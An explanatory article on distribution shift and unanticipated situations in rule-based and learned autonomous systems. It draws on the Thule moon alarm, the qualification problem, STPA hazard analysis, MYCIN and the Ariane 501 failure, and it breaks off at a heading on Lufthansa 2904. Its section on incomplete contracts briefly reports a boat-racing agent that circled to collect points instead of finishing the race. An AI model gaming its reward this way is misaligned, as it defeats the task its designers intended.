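# Distribution shift and unanticipated situations: how rule-based and learned autonomous systems fail, and why their operators miss it

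## What distribution shift and unanticipated contingencies are

Distribution shift is a difference between the statistical pattern of situations used to build a system and the pattern it encounters in use. An unanticipated contingency is a situation that the designers left out of their description of the world, so nobody planned a response to it. Both cause trouble for autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions with little or no human direction at each step, such as driverless cars, hospital robots and missile-warning radars. One accident can involve both, but they are different problems with different remedies.

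### The Thule moon alarm

In 1960 the US Air Force opened the first site of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) near Thule in Greenland. Four fixed antennas scanned the northern approaches for Soviet missiles with two fan-shaped beams, 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. Computers sorted the echoes, assigned a threat level and sent warnings to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. On 5 October, days after the opening, the rising moon triggered a level five warning, the highest at the time. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force's own account, the system reported an object crossing the lower beam and, twenty minutes later, the upper one.

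A radar finds distance by timing an echo. From 4,800 km, the range at which BMEWS had to detect missiles, an echo comes back in about 0.03 seconds. From the moon, 384,400 km away, it takes 2.6 seconds. By then the transmitter had sent many more pulses, and the equipment matched the old echo to a recent pulse, so the moon appeared to be within missile range. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that nobody had considered this problem while designing the system.

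People had considered other sources of confusion. In 1957 the Air Force required the builders to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. In March 1960 a British MP asked how the planned Yorkshire site would tell missiles from meteor trails, satellites or flocks of birds, and the minister answered that identification was "very certain" (Hansard, 1960). Neither list included the moon, although at least some people near the project almost certainly knew that it could return a radar echo. *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets* (Stone and Banner, 2000) describes pioneering experiments in detecting the moon with the Millstone Hill radar in Massachusetts, which also served as a development model for BMEWS.

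Accounts differ on what happened after the alarm. Ray describes a calm dismissal, as do Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department. In this version, NORAD treated the alarm as false because the computers predicted no points of impact. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* instead describes a "frantic flap", with bombers poised on runways until Brainerd Holmes, the project's manager, recognised the moon from a description over the telephone. Stone and Banner credit an Air Force captain at Thule, who switched off the transmitter in the affected sector and saw the echoes stop. In a version printed in the newspaper Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), the Canadian air marshal in charge at NORAD asked where the Soviet leader Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. The reported size of the apparent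 attack also varies, from one missile in Fryklund's *4-Minute Nightmare* (1962) to more than a hundred objects in the television re-creation reviewed in Time's *Television Actuals*.

The missing impact predictions are the best-supported detail, since they appear in both official histories and in the otherwise dramatic television version. It is harder to establish how frightened people were, because official historians had some reason to make the episode look orderly. The rival stories about who identified the moon may be partly compatible, since NORAD could have dismissed the warning before anyone knew its cause. Stone and Banner date the alarm to 6 September, probably by mistake, since both official histories give 5 October, as did an MP in a parliamentary question the following March (Hansard, 1961).

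The contractor proposed testing the lowest point of an object's computed orbit, which removed most but not all of the false alarms from the moon. A visiting engineer then saw that the radar could change frequency about every two seconds. A signal takes longer than that to reach the moon and return, so the receiver would always have switched frequencies before a lunar echo arrived. Ray lists other unexpected false alarms that followed, each needing its own fix. They came from vehicles driving near the antennas, signal generators that maintenance crews were using, and the growing number of satellites and their fragments.

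### Systems, operators and operating conditions

BMEWS was a rule-based system, which means that people wrote the rules it followed, such as raising the threat level if an echo met certain conditions. A learned system gets its behaviour from data or rewards. To build a traffic-sign detector, for instance, engineers collect thousands of labelled photographs and adjust the detector's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, without ever writing down what a stop sign looks like.

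Many autonomous systems combine learned components with written rules. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A car might use a learned detector to find pedestrians and a written rule to decide how much room to leave them. The detector can fail because its training photographs were unrepresentative, and the rule can fail because its author did not anticipate a certain kind of street.

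The operator is the person who supervises a system, reviews its output or takes over from it. At Thule and in Colorado, the operators could stop an error. Stone and Banner report that staff at the command centre had to confirm a warning by telephone with the radar site before an alert could go to the president or the bombers. The site was also new, and its operators had not seen a long run of correct warnings that would make checking seem pointless.

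Operating conditions are the stated places, weather, tasks and users for which a system is approved. In driving, they are called the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues tie every safety claim to these conditions, so nobody can assume a claim still holds once the system leaves them. But a statement of operating conditions need not list everything the system will meet within them. The 1957 requirement for BMEWS, for example, called for full-time operation in all weather, and moonrise fell well within those conditions.

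### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let *x* stand for an input, such as a photograph, and *y* for the right answer, such as "stop sign". Then p(x) describes how often each input occurs, p(y) how often each answer is the right one, and p(y|x) how probable an answer is once the input is known. The whole pattern of inputs and answers, p(x, y), splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

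The three standard kinds of shift each change one factor and hold its partner fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a car's camera system may be trained on daytime pictures and then used at night, when the images are darker but the correct label for a stop sign is the same. Hodge and colleagues also include changes in the system itself, such as blurred cameras, worn mountings that vibrate, and a temperature module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system works in Fahrenheit. They also include skewed data collection, where dangerous or expensive situations are scarce in the data from the start.

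In label shift p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Take a program that estimates from symptoms whether a patient has influenza, and suppose that 80% of patients with flu have both fever and cough, against 10% of other patients. In summer 2% of patients have flu. Among those with fever and cough, the share with flu is then

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 14%.

In winter, when 30% of patients have flu, the same calculation gives a patient with a feverish cough about a 77% chance of having it. Flu causes the same symptoms as it did in summer, but it is now the more likely explanation for a feverish cough. A program that keeps its summer estimates will miss many cases.

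Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a harder case, in which a new class of answer appears. A clinic can recalculate, as above, when the share of flu patients changes, but not when a new disease appears, because its records contain no figure for how often that disease produces a cough.

In concept shift, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. For example, suppose a post office fits a kiosk to last year's postage and prices then go up. The same parcels arrive in the same numbers, but the correct postage for each is different. In the flu example, p(y|x) also changed, so that change alone does not distinguish concept shift from label shift. In label shift, p(x|y) stays the same, so a clinic that knows the new share of flu can work out the new p(y|x). The post office cannot work out the new prices this way and has to obtain them.

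Real changes usually involve more than one kind of shift. Hodge and colleagues classify the example of a car designed for American roads and then imported to Britain as covariate shift, because the vehicles, weather and road layouts look different. The example also involves concept shift, because the correct side of the road changes, so an empty lane that looks the same in both countries calls for a different position.

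### Rare events, changed frequencies and gaps in the description

People often use "unexpected" for three different things. Suppose a car that reads traffic signs meets one warning of low-flying aircraft. If its designers listed that sign and found a handful of training pictures of it, the event is rare but foreseen. In a second case, a summer of roadworks makes temporary signs ten times as common as they were in the training data. The car is familiar with these signs, but their frequency has changed. In a third, the car follows a lorry carrying a stack of genuine stop signs to a building site. If the designers assumed that a real stop sign stands beside a road and applies to traffic, this event lies outside their description of the world.

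These problems need different remedies. More examples and a tested response will help with the aircraft sign, and new counts will reveal the roadworks. Even a careful count of the listed events won't reveal the lorry, because the list has no entry for it. Somebody has to extend the description or give the system a default that is safe when the description fails.

A gap in the description is different from a departure from operating conditions, and the map that Hodge and colleagues draw helps to separate the two. A Chinese road sign lies outside the operating conditions of a car built for Europe, while a sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside them, in a region that the data barely covered. The map also marks a region where the data were adequate and the model still failed to learn, so a system can fail without any shift. Designers who restrict a car to Europe have considered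 foreign signs and chosen to exclude them, so the Chinese sign is foreseen even though it lies outside the operating conditions. The moon over Greenland was within the system's operating conditions but unforeseen.

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of what happens. If 10,000 kinds of odd situation each occur on one trip in a million, then about one trip in a hundred includes one. A fleet that makes 50,000 trips a day would encounter roughly 500 of them daily. The long tail includes both events the designers foresaw and unanticipated contingencies.

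### Why one can occur without the other

Distribution shift is relative to a system's training data. A snowy street is ordinary for a system trained on pictures from Oslo but unusual for one trained on pictures from Phoenix. An unanticipated contingency is relative to the designer's model, meaning the objects, events and responses that the design provides for. The moon experiments at Millstone Hill suggest that a contingency remains unanticipated until the design provides for it, even if the designer's colleagues know about it.

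A distribution shift can therefore occur without an unanticipated contingency, and vice versa. A hard winter may bring far more snow than the training data contained, even though the designers listed snow and planned for it. Conversely, suppose a city's driving recordings contain funeral processions at the same rate as its streets do, but the car's planning rules have no entry for a line of vehicles that passes a red light together. Thule was closer to this second case. The moon's behaviour had not changed, and the system had no training data, only rules that did not account for the moon.

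A distribution shift does not always do harm. Suppose a sign detector misses 1% of signs by day and 10% at night. If 90% of signs appear in daylight, it misses 1.9% overall. If winter brings an even split between day and night, the overall rate rises to 5.5%, even though the detector has not changed. If summer puts 99% of signs in daylight, the rate falls to about 1.1%. Both changes are covariate shifts, but a shift does harm only when it brings more of the situations that the system handles badly. Unanticipated contingencies can be harmless too. A car that stops for any solid object in its lane may respond correctly to an object that nobody thought of.

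The work of building such a system, or judging whether it is fit for use, follows a rough order, starting with a list of the situations it may face. That list stays incomplete because of the qualification problem, the difficulty of writing down every condition on which an action's success depends. The next steps are to find the unstated assumptions in written rules, predict where learned parts will fail, and estimate how much remains unseen. Training and testing have to cover situations beyond the available data. Once the system is running, it needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs and a fallback, such as slowing, stopping or asking for help. Human review has to be designed so that operators keep catching errors even as a good record gives them reason to look less closely. After a failure, the builders have to find the cause and decide how broad the repair should be.

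## Listing the situations a system must handle, and why the list stays incomplete

Designers usually begin by listing the situations a system will face and how it should respond to each. They can probably never finish the list, because some conditions never occur to them, the known conditions combine in too many ways to check, and people change their behaviour once the system is running. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for the others.

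### The qualification problem and the frame problem

A rule for an action has to state when the action will work. In *Circumscription* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy gave the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. An author can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and a reader will still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

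McCarthy illustrated this problem with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A difficult solver suggests walking upstream to a bridge. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and then objects to the official solution because the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Nothing in the puzzle rules out these possibilities. Most people know which ones to ignore, and McCarthy wanted to give programs the same ability.

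The frame problem concerns what stays the same after an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a program with two rules, one for how painting changes an object's colour and one for how moving changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the program can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because it has no rule stating that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. With M actions and N properties, a designer needs almost M × N such rules. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000.

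Logicians have largely solved this technical problem with a default rule that a property keeps its value unless there is evidence that an action changed it. It is less clear how a program could work out which facts are relevant. Actions also have indirect effects, which *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) calls the ramification problem. For example, a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard also moves any spoon in the cup.

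These problems can contribute to the same accident. For example, the designer of a robot that drives through a puddle may have overlooked both that the puddle wets the wheels and that the robot needs dry wheels to brake well.

The qualification problem is serious only in an open world. A chess program can have a complete list of legal moves because the rules fix what matters. Designers can sometimes close the world in a similar way, as when they put a factory robot behind a fence. This protection lasts only while the surroundings stay the same. For example, software reused from the Ariane 4 rocket failed on the faster Ariane 501.

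### Turing's traffic lights

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, discussed an argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every circumstance. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both lights show at once. Turing wrote that stopping may seem safest, but that decision could cause further difficulty later. He agreed that providing rules for every eventuality appears impossible.

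Turing did not accept the conclusion that people cannot be machines. He distinguished a "rule of conduct", which a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at red lights, from a "law of behaviour", which describes what a body does, such as squeaking when pinched. People may obey complete laws of behaviour without having a complete set of rules of conduct. A neural network shows that this combination is possible, since its internal numbers determine an output for every input although nobody wrote a rule for each case.

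Turing did not prove that complete rules are impossible, and his example is easier to handle than it looks. A signal with three lamps, each on or off, has 2³ = 8 patterns. An engineer can list all eight, or write rules for the normal patterns and add "otherwise stop". The program then has a response to everything the signal can show, but making every response suitable is much harder, because whether stopping is safe also depends on things other than the lamps, such as a lorry close behind or a railway line under the car.

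### Combinations of known factors

Suppose designers do know every factor that matters. They describe a road scene by 20 factors, such as weather, light and road surface, and allow 5 values for each. This gives 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, cases. A simulator that ran a thousand cases a second would need about 3,000 years to run them all, and each additional factor would multiply the time by five.

Pairwise test design cuts this number by assuming that most faults are triggered by one condition or by two together. Engineers choose tests so that, for any two factors, every combination of their values occurs in at least one test. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so the tests must cover 4,750 combinations. Each test covers 190 of them, one for each pair. At least 25 tests are needed, because each pair alone has 25 combinations, and a known construction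 covers all 4,750 in 45 tests.

Covering only pairs of values reduces the number of tests but leaves out most larger combinations. Any three factors have 125 combinations of values, and 45 tests can include at most 45 of them, so at least 64% are never tested. If a camera fails only when low sun, a wet road and a white lorry coincide, the tests may miss the fault even though they include every pair of those conditions. The method also covers order and timing only if someone lists them as factors, and it cannot identify factors missing from the list, such as road signs carried as cargo.

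The number of combinations therefore adds testing work, which faster simulators and better sampling can reduce. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) point out in *Expecting the unexpected* that events missing from the list may also happen together, whether designers overlooked them or knowingly left them out after weighing cost and risk. Suppose designers leave out 1,000 kinds of event, each of which occurs independently on one trip in a million. Two of them will fall on the same trip about once in two million trips. A fleet making 50,000 trips a day would meet such a pair about every 40 days, and more often if the events share a cause, such as a storm.

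### People who adapt, and contracts with gaps

A system can also make its own list out of date by changing how people behave. Suppose a city's driverless cars always brake for people who step into the road. Pedestrians notice this and cross more freely, so the cars meet far more of them than recordings from before the launch would suggest. Some teenagers may start stopping cars for fun. Designers can foresee the general tendency but may not foresee the particular tactics, because people choose those after seeing how the system behaves.

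Economists have studied a similar effect in performance pay. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives two examples from this research. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Mechanics whose pay depends on completed repairs may mislead customers about what needs repairing. These examples make the mechanism plausible for autonomous systems but don't show how large the effect will be.

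The same economists explain why contracts have gaps. A complete contract would specify what each party does and receives in every possible state of the world, and people can almost never write one. Even a specific promise, such as to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. The parties may have failed to imagine the hurricane, or reasonably decided that covering it was not worth the drafting. They may leave out other conditions because a court could not verify them, or because they expect to renegotiate when they know more.

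Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions, the scores that learning systems are trained to maximise, are incomplete for much the same reasons. For instance, OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and the program circled to collect points from targets instead of finishing the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot will ignore it, because the reward function gives no value to vases. A human worker whose contract also omits vases will walk around it, because the contract has implied terms that come from law, custom, reputation and a sense of guilt. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult such outside norms. They do not propose writing the norms into the system, which they consider as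 impossible as writing a complete contract.

This is a research proposal, and the comparison with people has limits because a robot, unlike a worker, has no reasons to avoid blame except those its builders give it. But designers can already use one lesson from economics, which is that someone must have the authority to decide when a contract doesn't cover a situation. Designers can likewise settle in advance whether an operator or a fallback takes over when a situation isn't on the list.

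### Hazard analysis and STPA

Engineers cannot complete the list, but they can search methodically for missing entries. One older method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes as structured team brainstorming from the 1960s. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late" to each part of a process. For a pump, these give no flow, too much flow, backward flow and delayed flow, and the team looks for the causes and consequences of each. The guide words help the team consider deviations it might have skipped, but only deviations from a process that someone has already described.

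Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, addresses accidents in which every component works correctly but the components interact unsafely, as in the moon alarm at Thule. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) both describe the procedure. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them. They diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. They then consider how each control action could be unsafe, work back to possible causes, and turn the results into requirements.

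Take a hospital robot that delivers medicines along a corridor at 1.5 metres per second. The loss is an injury, and the hazard is that the robot moves too close to a person to stop in time. A program receives distances from a sensor and sends a brake command to the wheels when an obstacle is 1.2 metres away. STPA asks for several ways in which that command could be unsafe:

| Problem with the brake command | Example in the corridor |
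|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The sensor scans at ankle height and misses the raised leg of a patient in a wheelchair |
| Given when it should not be | The robot stops in a doorway and blocks a resuscitation team |
| Too late | The robot brakes at 1.2 metres on a wet floor |
| Ended too soon | The robot sets off again while a slow walker is still in front of it |

The wet floor can be checked with a short calculation. If the robot travels at speed v, takes time t to react and slows at rate a, it needs a distance of

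vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a braking rate of 1.5 m/s², this is 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres, which is less than 1.2. If water halves the braking rate, the distance becomes 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8 metres, and the robot hits the person although no part of it is broken. At 1.2 metres per second it would need exactly 1.2 metres on the wet floor, so the analysts would require a lower speed than that, or earlier braking.

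The team found this problem because the table prompted it to look for late braking and someone knew that cleaners wash the floor. If the team had listed only collision injuries as losses, it would have had no reason to look for infections that the wheels carry between wards. The table also gives no frequencies, so it cannot show which entry deserves the most money.

STPA can still protect against causes that nobody named. Suppose the analysts require the robot to measure how quickly it slows down each time it brakes, and to drive more slowly if it slows too gradually. That requirement covers worn tyres and spilled oil as well as the wet floor. At Thule, the telephone check before an alert gave similar protection, since it could stop a false warning whether or not anyone had foreseen that the moon could cause one.

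Evidence on how well the method works is limited. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Earlier knowledge of the defects they found would "likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", but that judgement was made in hindsight, when causes are easier to find. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items in an analysis can grow exponentially, and suggests using language models for some of the repetitive work.

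Learned systems pose a further difficulty. *UniSTPA* (2025) reports that existing studies of automated driving have mostly analysed separate modules of conventional systems, and have not covered end-to-end systems, in which a learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions. Analysts can write "fails to detect a pedestrian" in the table for an end-to-end system, but the control diagram will not show which pedestrians the system misses.

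### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with harm from systems in which nothing has broken. It divides scenarios into four areas: known and safe (area 1), known and unsafe (area 2), unknown and unsafe (area 3), and unknown and safe (area 4). Engineers try to move scenarios from area 3 to area 2 by discovering them, and then to area 1 by changing the system.

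*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a way to automate part of this search. A program generates layouts for a simulator and flags any that make the system violate its safety limits as area 3 scenarios for the engineers. This can reveal dangerous arrangements that nobody had considered. But a simulator can arrange only the objects and physical effects its builders included, so the search is better at finding new combinations of these than new kinds of objects or effects.

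The standard does not require a complete list. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises what it requires instead. Developers must set criteria for how much residual risk is acceptable and show that both known and unknown hazardous scenarios meet them. After release, they must monitor vehicles in use, partly to check whether their estimate was right. This is more realistic than requiring a complete list, but the evidence is harder to gather because nobody can directly count the scenarios in area 3. Statistical methods such as Good-Turing estimation, which works from the kinds of event seen exactly once, can give a partial answer. A scenario may also move back out of area 1 if people change their behaviour, even when the vehicle stays the same.

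### Ways to act without a complete list

McCarthy's answer to the qualification problem was circumscription, a formal way of reasoning by default. A designer writes that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The program then assumes that the only obstacles are those its facts imply, so if they imply none, it concludes that the boat can cross. If someone adds that the boat leaks, the program withdraws that conclusion. In ordinary logic, by contrast, adding a fact never invalidates a conclusion that already follows from the others.

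Defaults let a program act without checking endless conditions, and let designers add exceptions one at a time. In the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits and fires at a target. A simple default that assumes as few changes as possible also allows an outcome in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the target survives. Later formalisms fixed this, but no formalism supplies missing facts. McCarthy wrote that a conclusion reached this way is correct only if the program has taken all relevant facts into account, and called circumscription a "rule of conjecture" in real life. He also argued that probabilities do not remove the difficulty, because people usually settle on the normal interpretation before a bridge or a sea monster occurs to them.

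Another reply is to use general safety rules, such as "stop when unsure" or "change as little as possible", which need no list of events. Marron and colleagues argue that design principles applied in advance can help a system handle situations nobody predicted, as when a car stops for any solid object. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show that such rules quickly run into exceptions. The robot should perhaps knock over the vase if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to those patients. Designers still need to know where a general rule's response is safe. For the hospital robot, stopping is usually safe in a corridor but not in a doorway. A list of places where stopping is dangerous is much shorter than a list of everything that might happen, but it can also have gaps.

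Recent foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data, could supply many of McCarthy's unstated conditions because they contain a great deal of everyday knowledge that no designer had to write down. A question that spread online in February 2026 tests this. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, only five models answered correctly in all ten runs.

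The failures can occur even when a system has the relevant knowledge. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 tasks with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, surrounded by distracting numbers. The best model avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. The models could often supply the relevant fact when asked about it without the misleading task. The researchers selected items that exposed failures, so the percentage does not measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

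Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used a stricter test of 100 paired questions. In one version of each pair an unstated condition applied, and in the other a small edit removed it, for example by having a customer move a lamp instead of a couch. A model's score was how often it answered as if the condition applied when it did, minus how often it did so when the condition had been removed. A model that always says "drive" would score zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88, about the same as human raters at 0.87, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. Questions like the car wash one, where an object must be present, remained hard. When asked about walking across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose to drive only 46% of the time.

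The two studies differ on how much prompting helps. Wu and colleagues report that simple prompts substantially close the gap. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models and found a reliable improvement in only one of the twelve combinations. One prompt told the models to list the necessary conditions before answering, which is the task at issue in the qualification problem. It made GPT-5.4 slightly worse, because the model more often applied conditions that were not there. Every task in Wu and colleagues' study contains a trap, so a prompt that makes a model more suspicious in general could raise its score. Li and colleagues' paired test is therefore better evidence on whether prompts help a model judge which conditions apply.

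Newer models are better but uneven. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tests whether models act correctly on an unstated problem hidden in a story. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.1% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 22.0%, although Opus had the second-best score for recovering the facts. In *FDE-Gym* (2026), models build systems for a client. When three leading models had to discover the client's constraints themselves, their average score fell by 0.28, even though they asked more questions. Foundation models can thus fill many gaps in a designer's list, but the designer still has to find out which conditions a particular model overlooks.

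People cannot list every case either, and they also make mistakes with unstated conditions. When Opper put the car-wash question to 10,000 people, 71.5% answered correctly. It would be unreasonable to demand a complete list from a machine when nobody demands one from a human driver. But people differ, so a situation that confuses one driver may not confuse the next, while copies of the same program tend to share the same gap. A fleet can therefore repeat an error until someone notices it and changes the software.

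## Finding the hidden assumptions in a rule-based system

Designers write a response to each situation on their list, and every response depends on things they took for granted, such as how fast a vehicle can go or what a sensor reading means. These assumptions may hold for years and then fail when someone moves the system to a new setting. Reviewers can find many of them beforehand, but no single kind of check finds them all.

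### Four ways written rules fail

In a new situation a written rule can go wrong in four ways, shown here for the hospital delivery robot:

| Failure | Example | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| No rule applies | The lift sends a fault code that the robot's rules do not mention | An error message, a stop or a default response |
| A rule applies where it should not | The robot calls the lift as usual during a fire | Normal behaviour with a bad result |
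| Two rules conflict | The robot must stop for people and must keep doorways clear, and someone steps in front of it in a doorway | Hesitation, or a choice that depends on the order of the rules |
| The sensed condition does not mean what the designer thought | The laser passes through a glass door and measures the distance to the wall behind it | A sensible response to the wrong situation |

A missing rule is usually the easiest failure to notice, unless a default handles the case. Misapplied rules and misread conditions are harder to notice because the program finds a match and continues normally.

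### Checking rules against each other

A program can find many missing and conflicting rules before anyone uses the system. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes such a program for ONCOCIN, a system that advised Stanford doctors on cancer treatment. The checking program collects all the rules that set a particular dose, lists every combination of the conditions they use, and marks which rules apply to each combination.

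In their example, the dose of one drug depends on whether the patient's blood counts are high enough, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation. These three conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations. A default rule covered the four in which counts were high enough. Of the four with low counts, the two in which the patient was not in the first cycle after radiation had no rule.

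In another combination, two rules gave different doses. One used the previous dose, up to a maximum of 250 mg per square metre of body surface, and the other also reduced it for low blood counts. If the previous dose was 200 mg and the reduction 25%, the rules would give 200 mg and 150 mg. ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that succeeds, so the patient's dose would depend on which rule it tried first, and the doctor would see no error message.

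*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) adds circular rules to the faults that such programs check for. But like pairwise tests, these checks cannot detect when the rules omit a relevant factor, such as kidney disease.

### MYCIN and cholera

MYCIN was a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that, for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over.

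MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but included no concept of illness or death. If a user entered a newly discovered bacterium, the program displayed "unrecognized response", which at least showed that it had no rule for it. A rule did apply to cholera, so the program's advice looked like any other.

McCarthy qualified his own example by saying that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for the method. The experts he consulted disagreed about whether MYCIN was fit for sale. Some would have accepted it if someone kept its medical knowledge up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable because it had no way to detect cases beyond its limits.

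McCarthy's reply is reasonable for trained physicians, and MYCIN matched specialists when people used it as intended. But it makes the system's safety depend on an assumption about what the physician knows. That assumption would fail if a hospital gave the program to less experienced staff or sent its advice straight to the pharmacy. It could also weaken if years of good advice led physicians to check less. MYCIN never went into routine use, so there is no record of how often physicians would have caught such errors. Its designers could also have made it reject any infection outside the blood and the membranes around the brain.

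### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked on Ariane 4 and served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

The rocket tracked its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. Before launch, an alignment routine finds the directions of gravity and north, on the assumption that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4 this routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, engineers could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept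 it so that both rockets would have the same software.

The routine calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. According to SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error*, the software converted this number from a 64-bit floating-point value to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. If, for example, the bias had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 and grown in proportion to velocity, it would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5, too large for the integer. When the actual value exceeded the limit, the conversion failed and caused an exception, the signal a program gives when it cannot complete an operation.

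Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables whose conversion could fail, but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they believed that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Nothing in the source code explained why the three variables were unprotected, so outside reviewers had little chance to question the decision.

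The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any exception. The backup unit stopped 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned sharply, broke up and self-destructed.

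The overflow alone did not have to end the flight. The shutdown rule should not have applied, since both units were healthy and the failed calculation no longer mattered. The main computer then treated a fault report as a measurement.

### Why identical backups fail together

The two inertial units had identical hardware and software. This protects against random faults, such as a broken component. If each unit breaks down independently on one flight in 1,000, both will break down on only one flight in a million. Now suppose that a design error also stops both units on one flight in 10,000. The chance of losing both is then about

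1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/9,900.

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the design error, so a third identical unit would hardly reduce it. The situation was worse on Ariane 501, because the planned trajectory triggered the error.

The Board found that the Ariane programme had a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. It recommended treating software as faulty until accepted methods show that it is correct, and having sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error instead of stopping. The unit's good record may have made the error harder to suspect. According to the journalist Furniss, it had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. None of those launches could show how it would behave on Ariane 5's trajectory.

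A similar failure stopped the automatic processing of flight plans in the UK on 28 August 2023. NATS, which runs the country's en-route air traffic control, reports that the backup system had separate hardware, power and data feeds but used the same logic as the primary. A single flight plan stopped both systems within 20 seconds. They had processed more than 15 million plans over nearly five years. The Independent explains that the plan contained the code DVL twice, once for Devils Lake in North Dakota and once for Deauville in France. When the software searched for the point where the flight left UK airspace, it matched the code to the wrong place. NATS's design guide described a condition that would have prevented this, but the manufacturer accidentally left it out of the software.

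Shutting down was safer for NATS than for Ariane because staff could enter flight plans by hand, although far more slowly. NATS found no safety incidents, but 300,000 people had their flights cancelled. A backup with different logic would protect better against such errors, unless both designs took the same wrong assumption from a shared specification.

### Lufthansa 2904

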